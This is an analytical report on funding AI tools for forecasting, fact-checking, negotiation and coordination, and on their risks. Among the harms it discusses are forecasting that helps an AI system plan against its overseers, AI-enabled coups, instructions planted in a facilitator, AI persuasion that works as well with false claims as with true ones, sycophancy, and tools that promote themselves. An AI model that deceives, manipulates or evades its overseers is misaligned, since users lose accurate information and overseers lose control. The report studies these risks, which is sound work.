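Finnveden considers experiments with people the most urgent because researchers can't backtest people later, as they might with AI systems. For example, if a government wants to know by 2028 which kinds of AI advice help officials forecast events a year ahead, the experiment has to start by 2027, however much AI labour is available in 2028.

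### Software around existing models

Improving the software around a model is usually the quickest method, and it helps when the model is already good enough but nobody has turned it into a working product. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes improvements he was making to an AI writer for Community Notes. One was to search for keywords instead of the post's text, which is often biased or confuses the model. He also wanted a much better filter for bad notes. A small team could make changes like these in days or weeks, without a new model.

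The gains also disappear quickly, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that an improved tool can produce data that helps developers build the next one. For example, people rate each note that an AI note-writer publishes, and its developers can use those ratings.

### A share of computing power

Many AI tools give better answers when they can use more computing power. Once AI systems can carry out research themselves, computing power will also determine how fast developers can improve the tools. If an AI company could run the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers and used 1 per cent of them to improve forecasting, mediation and the checking of agreements, that would be 1,000 researchers, several times the few hundred extra people that 80,000 Hours would like to see in this field.

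Finnveden would therefore like to see small teams start on such tools inside AI companies. The teams could use unreleased models and work closely with colleagues who make very important decisions. Alternatively, an outside team could consult the companies regularly, so that if outside projects can no longer compete, people at the companies are ready to start their own or give the outside team privileged access to models.

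A promise of computing power does little by itself to ensure that a team gets it. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, over four years. The team was meant to build an automated alignment researcher, a risk-targeted tool. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. A later agreement would be more credible if it specified how much computing power the team gets each month and who can take it away.

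This method probably has the most uneven results. Years of persuasion may achieve very little until AI can do much of the research, and after that a tool might improve greatly within weeks.

### Removing barriers to use

Sometimes the technology is ready but people can't or won't use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that some buyers need strong privacy protection first. For example, a foreign ministry may like a forecasting system but refuse to send confidential cables to an outside company's computers. A funder could pay for a version that runs on the ministry's own machines, and for the security review.

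Community Notes shows how fast things can change once the last barrier is removed. X opened the programme to AI writers in July 2025. About 80 days later, Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reported that an AI account was ahead of every human contributor. It had written 1,143 notes, of which 174 were rated helpful, compared with 105 of the leading human's 443. The AI led because it wrote far more notes, despite its lower success rate of 15 per cent compared with 24.

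X was an unusually easy case because one company could remove the barrier by changing a rule. Removing a similar barrier in a ministry could take years.

### Building a tool or persuading others to build it

Finnveden distinguishes direct strategies from indirect ones. Direct strategies improve a tool or help people use and trust it properly. Indirect strategies use demonstrations, tests or arguments to persuade others, especially AI companies and governments, to invest.

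The same software could serve as a direct project or as a demonstration, but a funder should judge it differently in each case. A system that analyses draft treaties, for example, fails as a direct project if no negotiator ever uses it. It could still succeed as a demonstration if a minister saw it and set up a properly funded programme, even if the system became obsolete within six months and the team that built it went out of business. This makes indirect work much easier to attempt, and a demonstration also gives its builders quick feedback.

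The main risk of indirect work is that the minister does nothing, which is why Finnveden is only somewhat in favour of it. A funder could reduce this risk by asking applicants whom they would have to persuade and what that person has the power to do. "Raising awareness among policymakers" isn't a good answer to either question.

Demonstrations can have other benefits even if no investment follows. They might alert governments and the public that AI companies could soon understand events much better than anyone else, and lead them to demand more transparency.

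### When AI does most of the development

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the best method will change as AI takes over more of the work of building tools. Development effort will then stop being scarce, and progress will depend more on computing power to run the AI labour, trust from users, and ground truth for judging whether a tool is any good.

Funders should therefore be careful about paying for work that AI will soon do cheaply, and look for work that takes time for other reasons. Forethought recommends three kinds of data project:

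- Collect data now, such as a large set of human judgements about which decisions were wise.
- Set up ways to collect it continuously, for example by recording researchers' internal discussions.
- Design processes in which AI systems generate their own training data, as AlphaGo did.

Extra AI labour may not speed up the first two much, because they depend on people. There is a different reason to start on the third, which is that a model may be able to learn a great deal from a well-designed process before it can invent one. But the designer needs some reason to think the process leads towards the truth, and such a reason is easy to find for Go but extremely difficult to find for ethics.

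The other main recommendation is to prepare the organisations that could pay for large amounts of computing power, meaning AI companies, governments and the biggest philanthropic funders. They need to want the tools and be able to choose between them. A government that has spent a year using a mediocre forecasting system will probably be better at buying a good one than a government that starts during a crisis.

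The organisations with the most computing power may not have the best motives. Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives focus on testing tools and publishing the results. A charity with $1 million can't build a better assistant than a large AI company can, but it might be able to push companies to improve their assistants by showing which ones mislead users.

The first step depends on the tool. For forecasting, Forethought would fund the data and models needed for backtesting. Tools that track misinformation are more urgent. Careful organisations have an advantage in building them today because the work takes editorial judgement and expertise, but automation will let anyone with enough computing power build one. For conceptual research, the priority is to find training methods that don't just reward persuasive answers.

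Someone who accepts all this could still argue that funders should save their money, because a dollar of computing power may buy far more research in two years than a dollar of salary buys now. Forethought answers that the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal, so waiting until the tools are trivially cheap could be a mistake. This is a good reason to pay now for slow work, such as collecting data and training officials. It's a weaker reason to pay programmers now, unless the danger could arrive within those two years. A sensible funder might pay for the slow work immediately and keep a reserve for computing power.

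Forethought expects the same basic change even if AI only makes human developers much more productive, rather than replacing them completely. But if those gains took ten years rather than two, people who can build good products would stay scarce, and funding them would remain one of the best options.

### What funders have paid for

The most ambitious training programme so far was the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which the foundation said in its announcement "could be decisive in averting existential risk". The fellowship ran for 12 weeks from 14 July 2025 and paid stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows planned and built pilot projects with advice from experts, and could use a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the end, they were to present their work to possible funders, including the foundation, which said it might help some fellows start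 organisations.

Young's note-writer and *DeliberationBench* both seem to have come out of the fellowship. If so, that is encouraging for 12 weeks of work, since the note-writer published notes on a live platform and *DeliberationBench* became a research paper by March 2026, though both are a long way from averting an existential risk. Young wrote that he would probably look for money to start an organisation to improve the note-writer and promote X's open-source method of choosing notes to other platforms. Projects like his need funding after the fellowship ends, and without it a promising prototype can easily go no further.

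The foundation tried a competition in 2026. It set aside roughly $200,000 for entries submitted by 19 July, and its announcement, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, said the judges would rather give a few large prizes than many small ones. The foundation wants to build what it calls a full epistemic stack, which would let people see where a claim came from, how the argument for it fits together and how others have assessed it.

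A much larger programme shrank before it had funded anything. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning planned to give out $8 million to $10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. Applications closed on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

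Coefficient Giving's list of projects it wanted is still a useful guide to what a funder might support. It includes AI forecasters, tools that break vague questions into answerable ones, fact-checkers, and programs that read a debate and suggest bets the two sides could make. It also includes tests for sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users. Coefficient Giving pointed out that mild flattery often pleases customers, so companies have a lasting reason to keep it.

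Coefficient Giving expected to fund more forecasting projects than reasoning projects, because it was more confident about what good forecasting work would look like. But it expected AI to match or beat the best human forecasters soon, perhaps before 2030 without any specialised training. By July 2026, only months after applications closed, the leading systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI progress could therefore have overtaken a two-year grant to improve accuracy long before the grant ended. Grants for sycophancy tests, or for connecting forecasts to decisions, look less exposed to this risk, though their results are harder to measure.

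Coefficient Giving closed the fund but continues to make important forecasting grants through others, such as Navigating Transformative AI. In March, its open call for courses, fellowships and events still included both AI for epistemics and forecasting, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington. EA Funds has replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which supports forecasting alongside its main work on AI safety and governance. The new fund intends to make quick, early grants and tolerate failure, partly because it thinks a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon and the field has too few organisations to use it.

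Funders of coordination work have supported early-career researchers as well as products. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists one student who wants AI to help bridge disagreements about values and another who studies how the inner workings of AI models affect their behaviour in groups. The foundation also paid for a fellowship in Cape Town, according to *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Programmes like these might eventually produce good negotiation tools, but a doctorate takes several years, so the tools would be ready in time only if dangerous capabilities arrive fairly late.

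| Programme | Money | What it has led to so far |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship, 2025 | $25,000 to $50,000 per fellow | Prototypes and research, apparently including an AI note-writer and a benchmark |
| Coefficient Giving's request for proposals, 2026 | $8 million to $10 million planned | Fewer grants than planned |
| Future of Life Foundation competition, 2026 | About $200,000 in prizes | Too recent to judge |
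| Cooperative AI Foundation fellowships | Not stated | Trained researchers and early papers or posters |

None of these results shows that a tool came into use months earlier than it otherwise would have. Most of the programmes are too new to show this, and it is unclear whether any of the funders set out to measure it.

### Doubts about funding forecasting

The sharpest published criticism is *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which calls forecasting a solution in search of a problem because its supporters start with the tool and then look for decisions it might improve. The author accepts that funders should sometimes make risky grants in the hope of a huge success, but argues that this only works if they stop when the successes don't come. He sees no result from forecasting comparable to what work on other causes has achieved, such as freeing hens from cages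 or reducing malaria.

In his *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replies that forecasting research should instead be compared with think tanks, or with public sources of data such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to trace. He adds that serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers began only in the last few years. Although he raises money for forecasting research, he says he is uncertain whether it will have enough impact in future.

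The comparison with think tanks is fair, but it doesn't justify funding, because it means only that the evidence would be weak whether or not forecasting worked. One critic who replied to the chief executive raised a harder objection, that AI companies would probably have adopted much the same safety policies without the institute's advice.

A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* suggested that forecasting organisations should try to earn money, because paying customers are a sign that a service is valuable. The commenter had also found forecasting platforms rather addictive, so heavy use alone would be weak evidence of value. Asking for payment would screen out tools that nobody wants, but it would also favour the tools that companies are most likely to build anyway, such as forecasts for traders. Funders might get a better signal by offering to pay most of the cost of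 a tool for a ministry and asking the ministry to pay the rest.

The history of human forecasting is a good reason for funders to make later payments for an AI tool depend on whether someone is using it. A funder who waits for general evidence that better reasoning has improved the world will probably never know when to stop funding the tool.

### Has money changed the date of a technology before?

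In one of the best-known examples, several governments and the Gates Foundation finalised a promise in 2009 to pay $1.5 billion to companies that supplied poor countries with pneumococcal vaccines, which protect against a common cause of pneumonia. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had been immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The first vaccines to qualify were already far along in development when the donors made their offer, so the offer probably did more to speed up manufacturing and delivery than invention.

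This is encouraging for AI tools that already work but have no buyers. For example, several governments could promise to pay for forecasts of how a policy would affect the risk of a pandemic, if the system first reached an agreed level of accuracy on other questions. The method is harder to apply to mediation or philosophical advice, because nobody knows how to write a contract that rewards wise advice without also rewarding advice that only sounds wise. With vaccines, donors could specify which diseases the vaccine had to prevent.

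During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government ordered hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before trials had finished, and paid some companies to start manufacturing. Doses of a failed vaccine would have been useless, but the successful vaccines reached people sooner because several slow steps happened at once. A foreign ministry could similarly start its security checks and staff training while developers are still improving a tool. This would cost far less than a vaccine factory, but the motivation would be harder to reproduce, because in 2020 everyone could see the emergency.

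Prizes can also attract effort quickly. In March 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest across a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle completed 8 miles. In October 2005, when the prize was $2 million, five vehicles finished a similar course. But Waymo didn't offer driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until 2020. A prize for AI forecasting or negotiation might likewise produce impressive winners in 18 months but do almost nothing to shorten the time between a winning prototype and a tool the public can use.

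ImageNet is probably the closest precedent for funding a dataset. Researchers released it in 2009 after paying large numbers of people online to label millions of photographs, and started an annual contest the next year. In 2012, a neural network had an error rate of about 15 per cent on the contest's main measure, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best entry. Many researchers switched to neural networks soon afterwards. The people who labelled the photographs didn't need to know which method would win, and this is the best argument for starting now to collect data on negotiations or decisions, which takes a long time to gather. But negotiations and decisions are harder to label than photographs, since almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a dog.

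Nobody can observe when the technology in these four cases would have arrived without the money, but together the cases make it plausible that funders can bring some dates forward. They are most relevant to tools with a clear test and a known buyer, which includes most forecasting and fact-checking tools but little of the work on philosophy or long-range strategy.

### Estimating the speed-up

A funder can make a rough estimate of counterfactual speed-up before paying for a project:

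expected speed-up = chance of success × lead if it succeeds × chance that nobody else would have provided the same lead

Suppose a team has a 30 per cent chance of building a negotiation tool that people use. If it succeeds, the tool will be in use 9 months before similar ones would normally appear. But there is only a 40 per cent chance that no other organisation would have filled the gap anyway. The expected speed-up is

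0.3 × 9 × 0.4 = 1.08 months

or about 1.1 months. All these numbers are invented, although a lead of 9 months is in line with what good software has achieved in forecasting.

The average lead of 1.1 months is a little misleading, because each project has a 12 per cent chance of gaining 9 months and an 88 per cent chance of gaining nothing. A funder with this sort of portfolio should expect most grants to have no effect on timing, and a failed grant isn't necessarily a mistake. At the grant sizes Coefficient Giving had in mind, $100,000 to $1 million, each expected month gained would cost roughly $90,000 to $930,000.

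Doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the result, so in that sense they matter equally. What differs is how uncertain they are. The following table changes one input at a time over a range that seems plausible:

| Input | Range | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 15% to 50% | 0.5 to 1.8 months |
| Lead if it succeeds | 3 to 18 months | 0.4 to 2.2 months |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it | 5% to 80% | 0.1 to 2.2 months |

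The chance that nobody else would have done the work matters most here, because it could easily be 5 per cent for an oil-price forecaster and 80 per cent for a tool that helps two governments check an agreement. The result varies sixteenfold over that range, compared with a little over threefold for the chance of success. This suggests that funders, who usually study an applicant's skills and plan carefully, should spend at least as much time finding out what companies are about to do.

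The three inputs also affect one another. The projects most likely to succeed are often the ones that companies would build anyway. Suppose half of a funder's projects each have a 50 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance that nobody else would have done them, while for the other half the figures are 10 and 70 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 40 per cent, but the expected speed-up is now 0.45 months for the first group and 0.63 for the second, or 0.54 on average. Multiplying the averages would give twice the true answer, so funders should estimate the speed-up for each project separately.

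The tools also have to be in use before dangerous AI capabilities arrive, so if procurement is the slowest step, the funder should pay to speed up procurement rather than development.

### Checking the estimate afterwards

Funders can't check an estimate they never wrote down. In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin (2023) note that the usual ways of evaluating scientific proposals leave the grantmaker's view of a project's value implicit. But Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already often put probabilities on the outcomes of their grants and later compare them with the results. They could do the same for each of the three inputs.

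The chance of success is the easiest to check. The funder and the team agree before the grant on what would count as success, such as 50 officials using the tool every week by a certain date. After a few dozen grants, the funder can see whether about 30 per cent of the projects it gave a 30 per cent chance succeeded.

To measure the lead, the team can keep a fixed set of tasks and test every new general model on them with a short, simple prompt. If officials start using the tool in January and a general model matches it in October, the technical lead was 9 months. The funder should then ask similar departments when they began using anything comparable, because the general model may go unused for another year.

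Finding out what others would have done is much harder. One method is to follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If most of them build their tools anyway, or companies soon sell something equivalent, the funder's money probably made little difference. Coefficient Giving may have accidentally created an unusually good comparison group, since some projects may have gone unfunded because the fund was closing, not because they were weak.

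A single programme would still produce only a rough estimate. If a comparable tool appeared on time for 6 out of 10 unfunded projects, the best estimate of displacement would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. A more precise estimate would require several funders to record the projects that narrowly missed funding in the same way and combine the results over a few years. They would also need to start soon, because two years after a company changes its plans, the original plans are almost impossible to reconstruct.

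## Could speeding up these tools do harm?

A funder who speeds up a tool's development could do harm precisely because the tool works. Good forecasts could help an AI system plan against its overseers, good negotiation tools could help companies fix prices, and a fact-checker that everyone trusts could mislead everyone at once. The tools' supporters raise most of these objections themselves, and disagree with critics mainly about how large the harms are and whether careful design can avoid them.

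### Bringing dangerous AI forward

Work on an AI tool might speed up AI in general, which would leave less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. This could happen if the tool attracts money to AI, or if its developers discover methods that make other AI systems more capable.

Some tools would speed up dangerous AI only if they attracted more investment in AI. In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give automated negotiation as an example of a tool that contributes little to core AI progress. A successful negotiation tool might increase investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but it would also occupy talented people who might otherwise have worked on more general systems. The net effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably tiny. Qureshi also thinks any extra hype would be insignificant beside the billions of dollars that companies already spend.

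In an invented example, companies spend $100 billion a year on AI, a tool leads investors to add $10 million, and progress is proportional to spending. A year's progress then arrives about 53 minutes early. But some demonstrations could attract much more money. A defence ministry that saw an AI system forecast a rival's decisions might conclude that it needed the most powerful AI before the rival got it. The risk from hype is therefore greatest when people build demonstrations to persuade governments and AI companies to invest.

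Technical spillover is harder to dismiss. An AI agent plans by predicting what each possible action would lead to and choosing the one with the best result. Qureshi warns that work on forecasting might improve this planning, which could help AI systems disempower people. A minister would benefit most from forecasts of what a policy would change, and an agent would need the same kind of forecast to get around its overseers. Qureshi considers fact-checkers much safer to build. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect spillover from tools that automate research, because methods that work in one field may help to automate another. This is more of a problem for automated alignment research than for mediation.

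So far, general AI progress seems to have helped forecasting more than forecasting work has helped general AI. Much of the improvement in forecasting bots comes from better general models, and the software built around those models is often specific to forecasting. Training a model on forecasting questions is more likely than building that software to produce methods that other developers want. Developers could measure how much this training improves a model's other abilities by testing it on unrelated planning tasks before and after.

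Forethought's test for tools with real spillover compares the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if AI had progressed more slowly. In simple terms:

net benefit = benefit of having the tool earlier − (months of preparation lost × cost of losing a month)

In the earlier worked example, a 3-month speed-up raised the chance of having a tool before the danger from 40 to 50 per cent, which cut catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points. If every lost month of preparation adds 0.2 points to that risk, the project would do more harm than good if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than about 13 days. If a lost month adds only 0.02 points, the limit is about eight weeks. Both limits include the added risk from having less time to get the tool ready before the danger.

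A negotiation tool would almost certainly pass this test, while a breakthrough in automated research might not. Whether a tool passes can also change over time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that as AI applications do more of the world's important work, going without the useful ones will do more harm.

### Helping the wrong people

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that confidential coordination tools could enable price-fixing, crime rings and even coup plots. An officer who wants to overthrow a government risks being reported each time they sound out a colleague. A private matchmaking system could compare officers' views in secret and introduce only those who would join. The same system could also help dissidents find one another under a dictatorship.

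Other advances in AI could make such a plot more dangerous. Today, people who seize power need soldiers and officials to obey them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace those soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, so a very small group, or one person, could stage a coup even in an established democracy. Coordination tools could help such a group to form, though they wouldn't create the threat.

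Ordinary inequality is a more immediate problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bargained over real goods for the company's employees, who then met to exchange the goods. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once without telling the participants at first. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

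Opus got better prices and closed more deals, and the people with the weaker agent didn't notice they were losing out. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, according to the account Parekh quotes in *AI*. The participants were colleagues at one AI company, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere. But someone who doesn't know they got a bad deal has no reason to look for a better agent, so competition may do little to correct the inequality.

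Qureshi mainly replies that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences, or can't find a solution that would harm everyone less. Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they have trouble sharing information or making promises the other side can rely on. Better forecasting and negotiation would help with these problems.

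This reply is about the number of harmful decisions, but the amount of harm matters too. If 99 harmful decisions in 100 are mistakes and one is a successful coup, the coup could easily do more harm than all the mistakes combined. The reply also leaves out people who are neither mistaken nor malicious. Executives who fix prices, for example, usually understand what they are doing and have nothing against their customers, but do it for the profit. Forethought's worry that AI companies might collude against the rest of society is mostly about this kind of self-interest.

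Another assumption is that well-meaning people will get tools about as good as everyone else's, and about as soon. Forethought expects that they could fare worse by default, because some coordination tools need a lot of computing power, which wealthy users can more easily afford. Businesses also have stronger commercial reasons than governments to adopt these tools. Qureshi's reply is therefore fairly convincing for a public forecasting system but much less so for a secret, expensive AI negotiator.

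### Commitment races

Some coordination tools would let people bind themselves to a promise. For example, two AI companies that agreed to pause training could each put money under the control of an AI system. If either company broke the pause, the system would pay that company's money to the other. But a tool that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. In their main paper for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that commitment tools could lead to a race to extort others with credible threats of harm. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues more generally that being able to bind oneself changes the game theory of bargaining, cooperation and conflict.

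A hypothetical dispute between two countries shows how a race could start. Each country can stay flexible or commit irrevocably to fighting unless it gets most of what it wants. The first number in each pair is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A commits | 8, 2 | −20, −20 |

If A is sure to commit first, and B can see that it has, B's best choice is to give in. So each country has a reason to get the tool first and use it at once.

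The danger comes when neither country can see whether the other has committed. Let p be the chance that B has already committed. A expects 8(1 − p) − 20p if it commits and 5(1 − p) + 2p if it doesn't, so committing is better whenever p is below 0.12. If both countries reason this way, the stable outcome in which they behave alike is for each to commit 12 per cent of the time. They then fight in about 1.4 per cent of disputes, and each gets 4.64 on average, compared with 5 without the tool.

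A safer commitment tool would enforce only agreements that every affected party had accepted. This would rule out one-sided threats, although two countries could still make a deal to threaten a third if the tool didn't count the third as affected. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that humanity might lock in some choices before it is wise enough to make them. Expiry dates on commitments would help, but they would make long-term promises less reliable.

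### Wide access and designs that favour defenders

Qureshi wants decision-making tools to be widely available and key institutions to be ready to use them, so that no single group gets a dangerous advantage. This will probably take deliberate effort, because the most powerful people tend to get the best technology by default.

Wide access works especially well when defenders can use the same tool to undo an attacker's advantage. Forethought describes a system that would look for loopholes in a constitution or a company's charter. A faction with sole access could exploit the loopholes, but if everyone had the system, others could find and close them first. Defenders may not even need equally good tools, since checking whether a proposal would concentrate power is often easier than devising one that does so unnoticed. But defenders have to be able to see the proposal, so confidential tools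 are much harder to make safe.

The table below draws on Forethought's sketches.

| Tool | How it could do harm | How designers could help defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Group facilitator | A participant gets their way by lying to it or planting instructions | Let everyone inspect the process |
| Private matchmaking | Criminals find partners, or companies and states spy on what people want | Filter who can see which data |
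| Loophole finder | One faction exploits weak rules | Make it widely available |
| System that checks an institution's claims against its records | Someone leaks the records, or uses normal errors to ruin a department's reputation | Release findings without the records, and give the institution a right of reply |

The last tool could do a lot of good. Forethought's example is the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that better oversight could have prevented.

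Forethought thinks transparent facilitation and a widely available loophole finder have little potential for misuse. It isn't yet confident about which other designs are best, and has no settled answer for private matchmaking, which allows surveillance if it's too open and collusion if it's too private. Wide access wouldn't solve that problem, because criminals would have access too. Project Deal also shows that giving everyone a free negotiator might not protect them if wealthier people have a better one.

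### AI against expert persuaders

In written conversations, AI systems can now change people's minds more effectively than some of the most skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The discussion typically lasted about 14 minutes. Both the AI systems and the humans were trying to persuade the participants, and the researchers didn't tell participants which one they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

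The skilled humans were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers offered them prizes of up to £1,000, let them choose the subjects, and paid them to research those subjects for an average of eight hours. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could debate the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

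| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters' improvement after coaching wasn't statistically significant. No individual human reliably beat the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

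The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the 13 groups and conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the result of limiting the AI's length and speed.

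Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

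These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, a median of 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on the people who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. The researchers didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters more for an assistant that someone uses every day.

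The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text. A campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of most voters' attention, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of the experts in the study.

### Whether protection is keeping up

AI persuasion seems to be ahead of the tools that could protect people from it. AI beat elite debaters in experiments that started in October 2025, but the best AI forecasters didn't match superforecasters until July 2026. AI-written Community Notes still take hours to reach a verdict, and nobody can attach one to a private conversation. These systems do such different things that we can't tell from the dates which is improving faster. But persuasion may well stay ahead because feedback on it is easy to get, as Dai has warned.

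Part of a defence already exists. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract and count the claims in every message in their experiments, and to check them with web searches. A developer could build similar software into a browser to flag false claims while someone is chatting, so the main delay may be in making a product that people want to switch on. Such a product wouldn't protect them from an AI that made only true claims but left out important facts.

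AI companies could do more directly. Some models in the study were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. Since the audience can't tell which are which, a lot depends on how developers train and instruct their models. The designers of a mediator could also limit it to short messages, although people would then learn less from it.

Protective tools could make the problem worse if their developers train them to win approval, because this also trains a fact-checker to persuade. Still, persuasive AI isn't always harmful. Other experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that conversations with AI can lead people to reject conspiracy theories as well as adopt them. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

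### Early trust and lost skills

People tend to trust widely used tools, which leads more people to adopt them. Forethought worries that this could keep a mediocre early tool in place after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. Someone with an agenda could also build a biased tool that appears neutral. The next generation of models may then inherit mistakes from today's models by training on their text.

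Trust lock-in might be hard to escape, because people need good judgement to recognise a better source of advice. In his project ideas for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that if public reasoning became bad enough, people might lose the judgement they need to switch to a better source. He is especially concerned about ethics and other parts of philosophy, where there are few objective standards. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagines people using AI to defend false beliefs indefinitely.

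The evidence is mostly historical. Forethought mentions cults that cut members off from doubtful relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. Keeping people misinformed used to take a lot of human effort, and severe distortion tended to provoke opposition. AI could greatly reduce the effort required.

Even a sensible user may be unable to tell which tool is better. Suppose an established fact-checker is right 80 per cent of the time and a new one 90 per cent. A user would need to test each on about 200 claims to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few users will do this, but the independent evaluators that Forethought recommends could do it for everyone. Forethought also wants tools to be open to outside audits, which could settle disputes over which ones deserve trust.

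Several recent studies suggest that relying on AI can weaken people's own abilities, or their sense of how good those abilities are:

- Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this loss.
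- Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may have changed too.
- Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

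None of these studies tested forecasting or policy advice, and none followed people for years. Losing a skill also doesn't matter much if a reliable tool is always available, as with calculators and long division. Losing political and strategic judgement matters more, because officials need it to notice when an adviser is wrong. The experiment with Turkish students suggests that a tool's design can make a big difference. For example, asking officials for their own estimates first might preserve their judgement as well as reveal disagreements.

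### The reply that some tool will be first anyway

Careful builders might hold back so that people don't come to rely on an imperfect tool. Forethought replies that some tool will have a first-mover advantage anyway, and that things could turn out worse if people who worry about lock-in leave that advantage to those who don't. It similarly argues that coordination tools are so useful that someone will almost inevitably build them, perhaps with less thought for the risks.

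This argument is strong when a careless competitor is about to launch, but weaker when nobody else is close. In that case, an early product could lead people to start depending on AI for a particular kind of advice sooner, when the tools are worse. The argument also doesn't justify releasing a bad product, because a careful team that rushes out a mediocre fact-checker may become the kind of incumbent it wanted to prevent.

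The reply is also in tension with the main case for speeding up tools. If a similar tool would appear at the same time anyway, a project does little harm but also gains little time. The longer others would take to build it, the more time the project could gain, and the more of the harm it is responsible for. Supporters can reasonably say that someone else will build the tool soon, but badly. They are then claiming a better design rather than an earlier date, and should be able to say which parts of the design a competitor would get wrong.

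### Signs that a tool is doing more harm than good

A funder could agree with a team, before launch, to look for signs like these:

- An AI company uses the team's methods to improve its general agents before any of the intended users adopt the tool.
- Prices rise for customers after competing companies start using the same AI negotiator.
- People with cheaper agents keep getting worse deals and rate them as just as fair.
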